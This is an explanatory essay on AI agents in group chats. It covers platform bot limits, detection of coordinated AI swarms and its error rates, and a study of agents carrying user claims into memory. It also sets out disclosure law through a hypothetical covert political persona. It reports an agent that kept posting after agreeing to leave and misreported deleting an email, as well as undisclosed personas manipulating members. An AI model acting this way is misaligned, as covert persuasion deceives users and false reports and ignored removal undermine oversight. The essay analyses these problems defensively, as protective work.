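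The drawback is that a bot can't summarise or moderate a conversation it doesn't receive. Team Agent could suggest a meeting after a long exchange only because it was reading the conversation. Telegram administrators often have to choose between keeping a bot in privacy mode and letting it delete spam, because deleting spam requires administrator rights and a bot with those rights always receives every message. Members can at least see each bot's current privacy setting in the member list.

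### How much and to whom it can write

Telegram limits a bot to 20 messages a minute in a group, or up to 28,800 a day, according to its *Bots FAQ*. This protects a chat from flooding but hardly limits influence. The account that answered people in occupied Ukraine for fourteen hours posted at a far lower average rate across all its channels.

An operator could instead limit the agent's share of the conversation and the length of its messages. Limiting length has some experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI lost its lead over coached debaters when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as people do. Limiting share has only a precedent. The software behind Alex Ivy kept it to roughly 30 per cent of turns, but the researchers didn't compare this with other limits. If the members of a chat write 60 messages a day and the agent may write a tenth of the total, it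 can post six times. Such a limit might have reduced Clever Lamarr's chatter for the students in the mountain rescue exercise, but it would be a nuisance in a group that uses its bot to translate. Exempting answers that members ask for would help, provided nobody uses the exemption to keep the agent talking.

WhatsApp also caps the number of automated participants. Meta's *Groups API* lets a business invite people to groups of up to eight participants, and each group can contain only one business that uses the API. Song and colleagues found that three agents shifted people's views more than one agent making the same arguments, so a cap of one should remove that extra effect. Nobody has tested this in a real group. A cap also rules out harmless combinations, such as one bot for translation and another for the calendar, and it doesn't cover agents run covertly through personal accounts.

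Telegram takes the opposite approach and says that third-party AI bots are welcome to talk to users and to each other. One message can summon three guest bots, and "managed bots" let people create new agents from a link. Two bots can also exchange private messages if both have the right mode switched on. Group members who saw the bots agree would not know that they had coordinated beforehand. Telegram's older FAQ still contains the previous rule, that bots can never see each other's messages, which would mislead an administrator who relied on it. Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication* gives the current conditions, leaves developers to prevent endless loops, and recommends limits on speed, length and time. Without such limits, two agents can easily fill a group chat with messages to each other, as Ash and Flux might have done if they had not stopped after an hour.

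All three messaging platforms restrict contact that people haven't asked for. Discord forbids developers to contact users without explicit permission, and Telegram forbids bots to harass or spam people with unsolicited messages. On WhatsApp, AI providers can send ordinary service messages only in reply to a user, within 24 hours. If Marta had run her agent as a Discord app, its Thursday message to Jonas would have broken the rule unless he had agreed to be contacted. Discord also forbids using its data to profile people or their relationships, which arguably covers a list of who is wavering. Asking for permission is easy, so the contact rule hinders useful bots very little. But on Discord and Telegram it is a rule for developers, and enforcing it probably takes a complaint.

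Telegram bots can now send "ephemeral" messages inside a group that only one member sees, which makes private contact harder to notice. This is a sensible way to welcome a newcomer or show someone a personal summary without cluttering the chat, but it also means that people in the same group may not see the same messages. In a tenants' group, a bot could give each member a different summary of an argument about rent, and they would have to compare screens to find out. An administrator could ask bot operators to switch the feature off for anything that concerns the whole group.

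### Detecting accounts that agree too well

Limits on bots don't affect undisclosed AI personas until platforms find them. Schroeder and colleagues propose monitoring live traffic for coordination that would be very unlikely among independent accounts, with public audits of the monitoring. Platforms would look at how accounts behave, so nobody would have to judge whether messages are true.

Suppose 1,000 posts appear in a day and two accounts each comment on 20 of them, chosen at random. On average, they would both comment on 0.4 posts (20 × 20 / 1,000). The probability that they both comment on ten or more of the same posts is less than one in a trillion. Even if a platform compares all 50 million pairs among 10,000 accounts, it should almost never find that much overlap by chance.

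Accounts that coincide so often didn't choose their posts independently, but they may still belong to different people. If a tenants' association emails out a list of ten posts about rent, dozens of members may comment on all ten within an hour. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that malicious coordination is hard to distinguish from real grassroots campaigns, which also produce bursts of activity. They expect operators to train their agents to imitate such campaigns, so a detector that ignores everything that looks like activism will also miss the swarms that imitate it well.

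The method would probably have worked on the 163 Telegram accounts that posted identical comments, or on the fox8 accounts that kept replying to each other. It would have been little use against the Zurich experiment, because the accounts there almost never commented in the same discussion. Schroeder and colleagues aim only to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover, and they regard detection as a permanent arms race.

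### When most flagged accounts are human

Most accounts on a platform belong to people, so even a fairly accurate detector can flag more people than bots. Schroeder and colleagues give no error rates, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 100,000 accounts belong to a bot swarm and the rest belong to people. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the swarm and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the people would flag 900 bots and 1,980 people.

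On a platform with 1,000 swarm accounts and 99,000 people, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the swarm and wrongly flags 2 per cent of people would flag 900 swarm accounts and 1,980 people. Only 31 per cent of the flagged accounts would belong to the swarm. The platform could set a stricter threshold that catches 60 per cent of the swarm and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of people. It would then flag 600 swarm accounts and only 99 people, but miss the other 400 swarm accounts.

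The average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated in one group. A platform could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2 per cent while silencing most of a tenants' campaign. Suppose 2,000 of the 99,000 people belong to the campaign and the detector, at the original threshold, wrongly flags 60 per cent of them, or 1,200. The other 780 false flags are spread among 97,000 people, an error rate of 0.8 per cent.

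How a platform responds to a flag therefore matters as much as the detector. If the platform bans everyone it flags, it removes 1,980 people. If it asks for a passkey first, as Reddit plans to, and 95 per cent of those people pass, it wrongly restricts 99. Activists with good reasons to avoid such checks would probably fail more often, and an operator with enough devices might get some agents through. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly that they have flagged an account for signs of coordination, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. Without one, people could use false accusations to discredit real opponents as bots.

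Schroeder and colleagues also propose optional "AI shields" for users. A shield would label posts that probably come from a swarm, give a short reason, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. Nobody would lose an account because of a wrong score, and the scoring could run on the user's own device, which would be better for privacy. But if users' reports feed a shared warning system, a swarm could report its opponents and approve its own posts.

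The other defences in the article are also proposals. Researchers would test detectors against simulated swarms, and an AI Influence Observatory network would publish verified reports of incidents. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread and would publish audited figures on bot traffic. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that companies will do all this voluntarily, because they earn money from engagement, which fake accounts can inflate. They suggest excluding non-compliant platforms from advertising markets or app stores, but warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms they dislike. For Africa, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* proposes several layers of governance, including civic institutions and regional coordination.

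They are most cautious about agents that answer a swarm with labelled counter-messages. A government could use such agents to suppress dissent, and too many of them would crowd out human messages with more AI text. They would accept these agents only under independent oversight, with public criteria, and where someone has verified the manipulation.

### What an agent keeps

Telegram bots run on their developers' own servers, so the developer has full control over an agent's memory. Platforms can set rules for stored data, but they depend on the developer to carry them out.

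*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures what can go wrong when an agent saves a claim. In one example, a user insists that throwing things away is never right and describes a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saves this as a preference. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client and doesn't mention the method, but the agent advises the client to catalogue every item.

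The benchmark tested sixteen models on 1,600 tasks, using OpenClaw and a similar program called Hermes-Agent. Each task consisted of a five-turn chat followed by a second chat with three neutral questions. Only notes the agent had chosen to write could carry over. Another language model rated the answers on whether they sided with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or extended it. Averaged across these four measures, the agents failed in 68.1 per cent of runs when they had saved the claim and in 35.6 per cent when they hadn't.

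Some of this gap may arise because agents that would have agreed with the claim anyway were also more likely to save it. But all 32 combinations of model and program agreed with the claim more often after saving it. Newer models failed much less often overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. Still, the newest models in four families failed 2.4 times as often when they had saved the claim as when they had not.

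In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent's notes gave the claim more authority than the user had, for instance by recording it as a settled fact, and in 25 per cent they left out where the claim came from. OpenClaw saved 77 per cent of claims that users presented as a procedure for future tasks, but only 7 per cent of those they presented as opinions. A group member who writes "from now on, always do it like this" may therefore have more lasting influence than one who writes "I think". A researcher gave Ash its constitution in a similar way.

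Mao and colleagues tested corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the failure rates when the second chat stayed on the same subject:

| Correction | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| User tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

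The improvements look small because this model saved the claim in less than a quarter of runs, and it failed 30 to 33 per cent of the time even when it had saved nothing. A strong instruction against saving, given before the agent could write a note, also reduced failures to about that level, and it cut the share of runs with a saved claim from about 23 to 14 per cent. A weak warning had less effect.

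In a related test, about three quarters of the saved claims remained after two rounds of asking the agent to edit its notes, although the agent relied on them less. This result and Ash's mistaken report that an email was gone are good reasons to check the files instead of trusting an agent's report that it deleted something. Telling the agent to distrust every note worked best but would also make it rely less on correct notes, and Mao and colleagues didn't measure how much useful personalisation would be lost.

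All these chats had a single user. In a group, one member's claim could shape the answers everyone else gets, and nobody has tested the corrections in groups. Even so, operators can already use several controls.

Platforms and group administrators can give an agent a separate memory for each group. OpenClaw separates conversations by default but shares the agent's notes between them, so Marta would have to set up a separate agent for the tenants. Separate memories would prevent the leaks between channels that Team Agent's users worried about. But the agent would also be unable to use helpful information that people had given it elsewhere.

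OpenClaw also uses labels for owner, agent and untrusted material, but "untrusted" doesn't identify a person. A better note would record that Jonas wrote in the tenants' chat on Monday that he didn't want to speak alone. Anyone checking the note could then ask Jonas whether it was still true. But the agent would keep a more exact record of who said what, which some tenants may like even less than a vague one.

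A person could also review an agent's notes before they become permanent. Ash, Doug and Mira edited their files too often for most owners to read every change, but each made only about one edit a day to long-term memory, which an owner could manage to review. Such a review might have caught the link to the constitution, though not the rules that the researcher added to the document afterwards. Members would have to accept that the owner reads notes about them. Mao and colleagues tested an instruction to the agent, but human review remains untested.

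Telegram requires developers to delete people's data when they ask, when the bot no longer needs it and when the bot shuts down, with a few exceptions. To comply, an operator has to clear old sessions, daily notes and backups as well as the main memory file. Ash, for example, removed the researchers' names from its notes, but they remained in its open conversation. Asking the agent about the deleted information in a new session is an easy extra check.

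### Getting an agent out

Ash kept responding on its Discord server after it had agreed to leave. An administrator's mute or ban would have stopped it regardless of what the model wrote, because the platform enforces it. Discord also requires apps to respect users' decisions to block them or remove them from a server. Muting a harmless agent does little damage, so it makes sense to mute first and investigate afterwards.

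An agent should rarely have the power to remove people, which Ash had. Telegram forbids bots from using such privileges except for the purpose they were granted for, but that rule doesn't stop an agent that somebody has persuaded to use them differently. A moderation bot could instead hide a message until a person has reviewed it, though permanently removing spam would then take longer, mostly at night.

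A ban removes a bot from one group. To stop someone from using it anywhere, its owner or the platform has to revoke its credentials. A Telegram bot logs in with a token, a secret string that lets anyone who has it control the bot. If someone steals the token, the owner can generate a new one through BotFather. Telegram holds developers responsible for whatever others do with their credentials. If an impostor has also changed the agent's files, as happened with Ash, a new token would not undo those changes, so the owner would also need to restore a clean copy.

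Platforms or administrators should then tell members which account was involved and who ran it, as far as anyone knows, and label its old messages. Without labels, later readers may still mistake comments from deleted accounts for the views of real members. Schroeder and colleagues' proposal to disclose flagged accounts would partly fix this. Any notice should wait for good evidence, since a public accusation is hard to take back. The moderators of r/changemyview handled disclosure well by listing the accounts and explaining the experiment, but the researchers had already admitted to running it.

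Platforms mostly rely on rules to keep removed bots from returning. Discord forbids developers to recreate an app it has removed or to create a very similar one. Telegram forbids bots to evade bans by running on credentials that other users supply. Neither rule makes return impossible, because a bot's persona is a text file that works just as well under a new name. In occupied Ukraine, new automated accounts replaced silenced ones within three days. Administrators of a private group can make return harder by approving new members individually and preventing them from posting links or private invitations for the first few days. These limits also delay honest newcomers, and an agent that follows the rules for a week will get through.

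An administrator has even fewer options if a member misses the agent after it is gone and starts pasting in answers from a private copy, as users did for the Spiral Personas. A person runs the account, so it would pass any check that the user is human. The group can ask members to label AI-generated text or limit how much of it they post, but it has to rely on them to admit using AI.

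## What disclosure and chatbot laws require of a bot in a group

The European Union, California and China all require some chatbots to disclose that they are AI. A law can be enforced through fines or lawsuits, unlike a group's own request to label AI text. But lawmakers mostly had in mind one person talking to one chatbot, and it is often unclear how the wording applies to a group.

Suppose that in December 2026, a month before an election, a small political consultancy puts an AI persona called Lena into a private chat group of 200 people. The consultancy built Lena from OpenClaw and another company's language model. Lena has its own account, a photo and an invented life story. It argues about politics in the group, keeps notes on the members and writes privately to those who seem undecided. Nobody has told the members that Lena is an AI.

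### Who has to disclose in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Article 50(1), as published on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026.

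The consultancy is probably Lena's provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of an organisation that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service under its own name. Lena's case differs slightly because the consultancy has hidden its name. Read literally, the definition might let it escape the duty that way, which lawmakers are very unlikely to have intended.

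If the consultancy had rented a finished chatbot, the company that made it would be the provider and would have to build in the disclosure. The consultancy would only be a deployer, and Article 50(1) places no duty on deployers. The consultancy could then instruct the chatbot to deny being an AI without clearly breaking this rule. A company that modifies a system, for instance by training it on new data, can become the provider of the new version, but rewriting a persona file is a much smaller change.

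The platform and the group's administrator have no duty under Article 50 if they only pass on Lena's messages.

### What the members have to learn, and when

Members must be told clearly that Lena is an AI, no later than their first interaction with it. According to the European Commission, calling a bot an "assistant" is too vague, and a notice in the terms of use is not enough. Lena must also say it is an AI when people ask what it is or seem confused about that.

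The guidelines add that an agent should disclose whom it acts for. Lena's group would probably find this more useful than knowing that the agent is an AI, since members could then judge the agent's arguments as those of a paid campaign. But Article 50 itself only requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, so the consultancy could argue in court that it didn't have to name itself.

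The guidelines are clearer about people who join later, because each person's first interaction counts separately. A single announcement in the chat would therefore soon be inadequate. If 5 per cent of the members left each month and new people replaced them, about 46 per cent of the group after a year would have joined since the announcement (1 − 0.95^12). A permanent label beside Lena's name would reach these newer members too. The guidelines also call for a notice at the start of each interactive session, so Lena should probably identify itself again when it first writes to someone privately.

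The consultancy's duties to members who read Lena's messages but never answer are less certain. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange, which the AI can start. A silent member could reply at any time but may not yet be interacting with Lena in the legal sense.

Providers don't have to disclose an AI if its nature is obvious. The European Commission limits this exception to cases that leave almost no doubt, and people's general awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. Lena, with its photo and life story, would not qualify. Another exception covers systems that the law authorises for investigating crime, including undercover AI agents, provided there are safeguards for other people's rights. The police could therefore sometimes legally use an undisclosed bot when the consultancy could not.

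The Act also excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The guidelines mention studies of whether people can tell an AI from a human, so the disclosure duty might not have covered the Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts even if it had existed then. Research ethics and data protection rules still apply to such studies.

### Political messages and manipulation

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. That includes politics, but the guidelines don't count messages in a closed, private group as published. Their example is a "small" group, so this exception may not cover a group that has 200 members or that anyone with a link can join. The duty also doesn't apply if someone holds editorial responsibility for the text and a person has properly reviewed it, which takes more than a quick check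 for spelling mistakes.

The AI Act also requires a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content. Group members can't see this mark, so it doesn't replace the duty to tell them that they are interacting with an AI. A 2026 amendment, the Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the mark if their systems were already on the market before 2 August that year. It did not delay the disclosure duty.

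Lena might also break the Act's ban on certain manipulative practices, which has applied since February 2025. The ban, in *Article 5*, covers using an AI system as well as selling it, so it can apply to a deployer. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists conditions that must all be met. The system has to use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

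Pretending to be a neighbour is deceptive, and the ban mentions groups as well as individuals. The other conditions are harder to meet. A regulator would need evidence that Lena had impaired members' judgement and changed a decision, even though friends, news and the rest of the group were also influencing them. It is also debatable whether voting for a different legal candidate counts as significant harm. A fraud like the fake cryptocurrency wallet on @americanpatriotus would fit the ban much better.

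According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. This could matter if Lena invented a false story without instructions. But the consultancy could point to the word "purposefully" in the Act's text to argue against that reading. The prohibitions that the Omnibus added from 2 December concern sexual imagery and child abuse material, not political persuasion.

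Data protection law may restrict Lena's notes more effectively than the AI Act does, because it gives special protection to information about people's political opinions.

### Fines in the EU

National authorities would normally enforce Article 50 against the consultancy, and any member could complain to them. The EU's AI Office is solely responsible for certain systems whose provider also made the model, and for systems built into very large online platforms, but Lena is in neither category. When the AI Office supervises a system, it can order companies to explain how the system works and to keep documents, which could include an agent's instructions.

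The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or, for a company, 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. A consultancy with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000, which a well-funded campaign might accept as a cost. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* describes the authorities and fines but no enforcement cases. Article 50 has applied for only about four months.

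### California's two laws

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001 of 2018, covers the use of bots to communicate online with people in California. It defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. As enacted, it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of a message, if the purpose is to encourage a commercial transaction or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly and conspicuously discloses that the account is a bot is not liable.

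Lena's private messages about the election could fall under SB 1001 if the group has Californian members. Its messages about a rent dispute or a petition would not, even if they were just as deceptive. The state would have to prove that the consultancy intended to deceive people about the content of the messages, and a false identity alone may not prove that. It is also unclear whether the group counts as "online", which the law defines in terms of public-facing websites and apps, because the group is private but anybody can download the app.

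SB 1001 places no duty on platforms and sets no penalties of its own. Lawyers generally expect California's attorney general to enforce it through the state's unfair competition law. It has been in force since July 2019, but public enforcement seems to have been rare or nonexistent.

SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give adaptive, human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the company offering it must give a clear notice that it is not. The company must also have a protocol for handling conversations about suicide. When it knows a user is a minor, it must repeat the notice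 at least every three hours during continuing conversations.

Lena might meet the definition of a companion chatbot because it has a memory and sends friendly private messages. But SB 243 places its duties on whoever makes a "companion chatbot platform" available to users. One persona in someone else's chat app doesn't look much like a platform, and the group's members never signed up as its users. The three-hour reminder is also hard to apply when several teenagers enter and leave the same conversation at different times.

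SB 243 lets anyone actually injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. If all 200 members could sue over one violation each, the total would be at least $200,000. Most would probably struggle to show an injury, because finding out that Lena was a bot may not count as one.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's rules on human-like interaction services have applied since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services offered to the public in China that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with users. The final wording may differ. Lena might meet the draft's definition if it befriended members, but a bot that only answered factual questions probably would not.

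The draft required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI. Providers also had to remind users with pop-ups or similar notices when they first used the service, logged in again or showed signs of dependence, and suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The draft prohibited providers from using misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. Authorities could issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

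These duties suit a company with its own app. Members of Lena's group log in to the chat app, not to Lena, and Lena can't make the app show a pop-up. It could post a reminder in the group, but one member may have been talking to it for two hours and another for two minutes. China's much wider controls on political speech would probably be a greater obstacle to the consultancy than these duties.

### Members' own bots, pasted text and operators abroad

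Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act may require a member who runs a bot, as Marta does in her tenants' chat, to disclose it, even though it places no such duty on a business that rents a finished chatbot. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties, but not from providers' duties. Marta may therefore have to disclose her OpenClaw agent if assembling it makes her a provider. A regulator would be unlikely to start with her, but the Act doesn't clearly exclude her.

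On WhatsApp, Marta's agent also posts through her own account, so its messages are mixed with hers. The European Commission's guidelines require disclosure of the AI-written messages unless a person has properly reviewed and sent them, and it is not enough that a person could have stepped in. Under California's bot law, Marta's account might not count as a bot if she writes a fair proportion of the messages herself.

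These disclosure rules mostly don't cover a member who pastes in an answer from a private chatbot. Under the guidelines, reading AI text that another person passes on is not direct interaction with an AI, and in California the person's account does not count as a bot. So the Reddit users who posted their chatbots' manifestos would usually have had no duty to label them. China's separate rules on labelling AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, do require users who publish such content online to declare it, but it is unclear whether a message in a private group counts as publishing.

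Moving abroad would not free the consultancy from these laws. The AI Act can apply to a foreign provider if people in the EU use its system's output, though incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough. The consultancy might not foresee that a member would move to Spain, but if its agent writes to her about Spanish politics, the use there is foreseeable. California's bot law likewise depends on whether the person the bot communicates with is in California. Finding an operator like the man behind @americanpatriotus is a harder problem, because fines do little to deter someone nobody has identified.

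### Anonymous speech

Requiring every bot to disclose itself, whatever its purpose or audience size, would be a simple way to close many of these gaps. Civil-liberties groups have objected that this could endanger anonymous speech. A person accused of being a bot might have to reveal who they are to prove otherwise, and political opponents could make such accusations on purpose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposed an early version of California's bot law partly for this reason.

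American courts also protect anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. People write the instructions for bots, so a bot can be a means of expression much like a leaflet. A compulsory label may change how readers receive it, and could spoil the joke if the bot is satirical. California's law avoids some of these problems by covering only deception about sales and elections, but it leaves out most of what an agent might do in a group.

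Supporters of wider duties can reply that only automated accounts would need a label. "This account is automated" doesn't reveal who runs the account, so a dissident could label her bot and still keep her name secret. People who use AI to translate or polish messages they send themselves would not need a label. This answers the objection about operators' names quite well, but not the one about false accusations. A law could reduce that danger by putting the burden of proof on the accuser and forbidding platforms to demand identity documents just because someone has reported an account.

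The European Commission's advice that agents should also name the person they act for is harder to reconcile with anonymity. Naming that person is reasonable for a paid consultancy trying to influence an election, but it could be dangerous for a woman who runs a bot to help tenants organise against a powerful landlord. Requiring all automated accounts to be labelled, but only paid campaigns to name their sponsor, would protect her anonymity and still let Lena's group know who was trying to persuade them.
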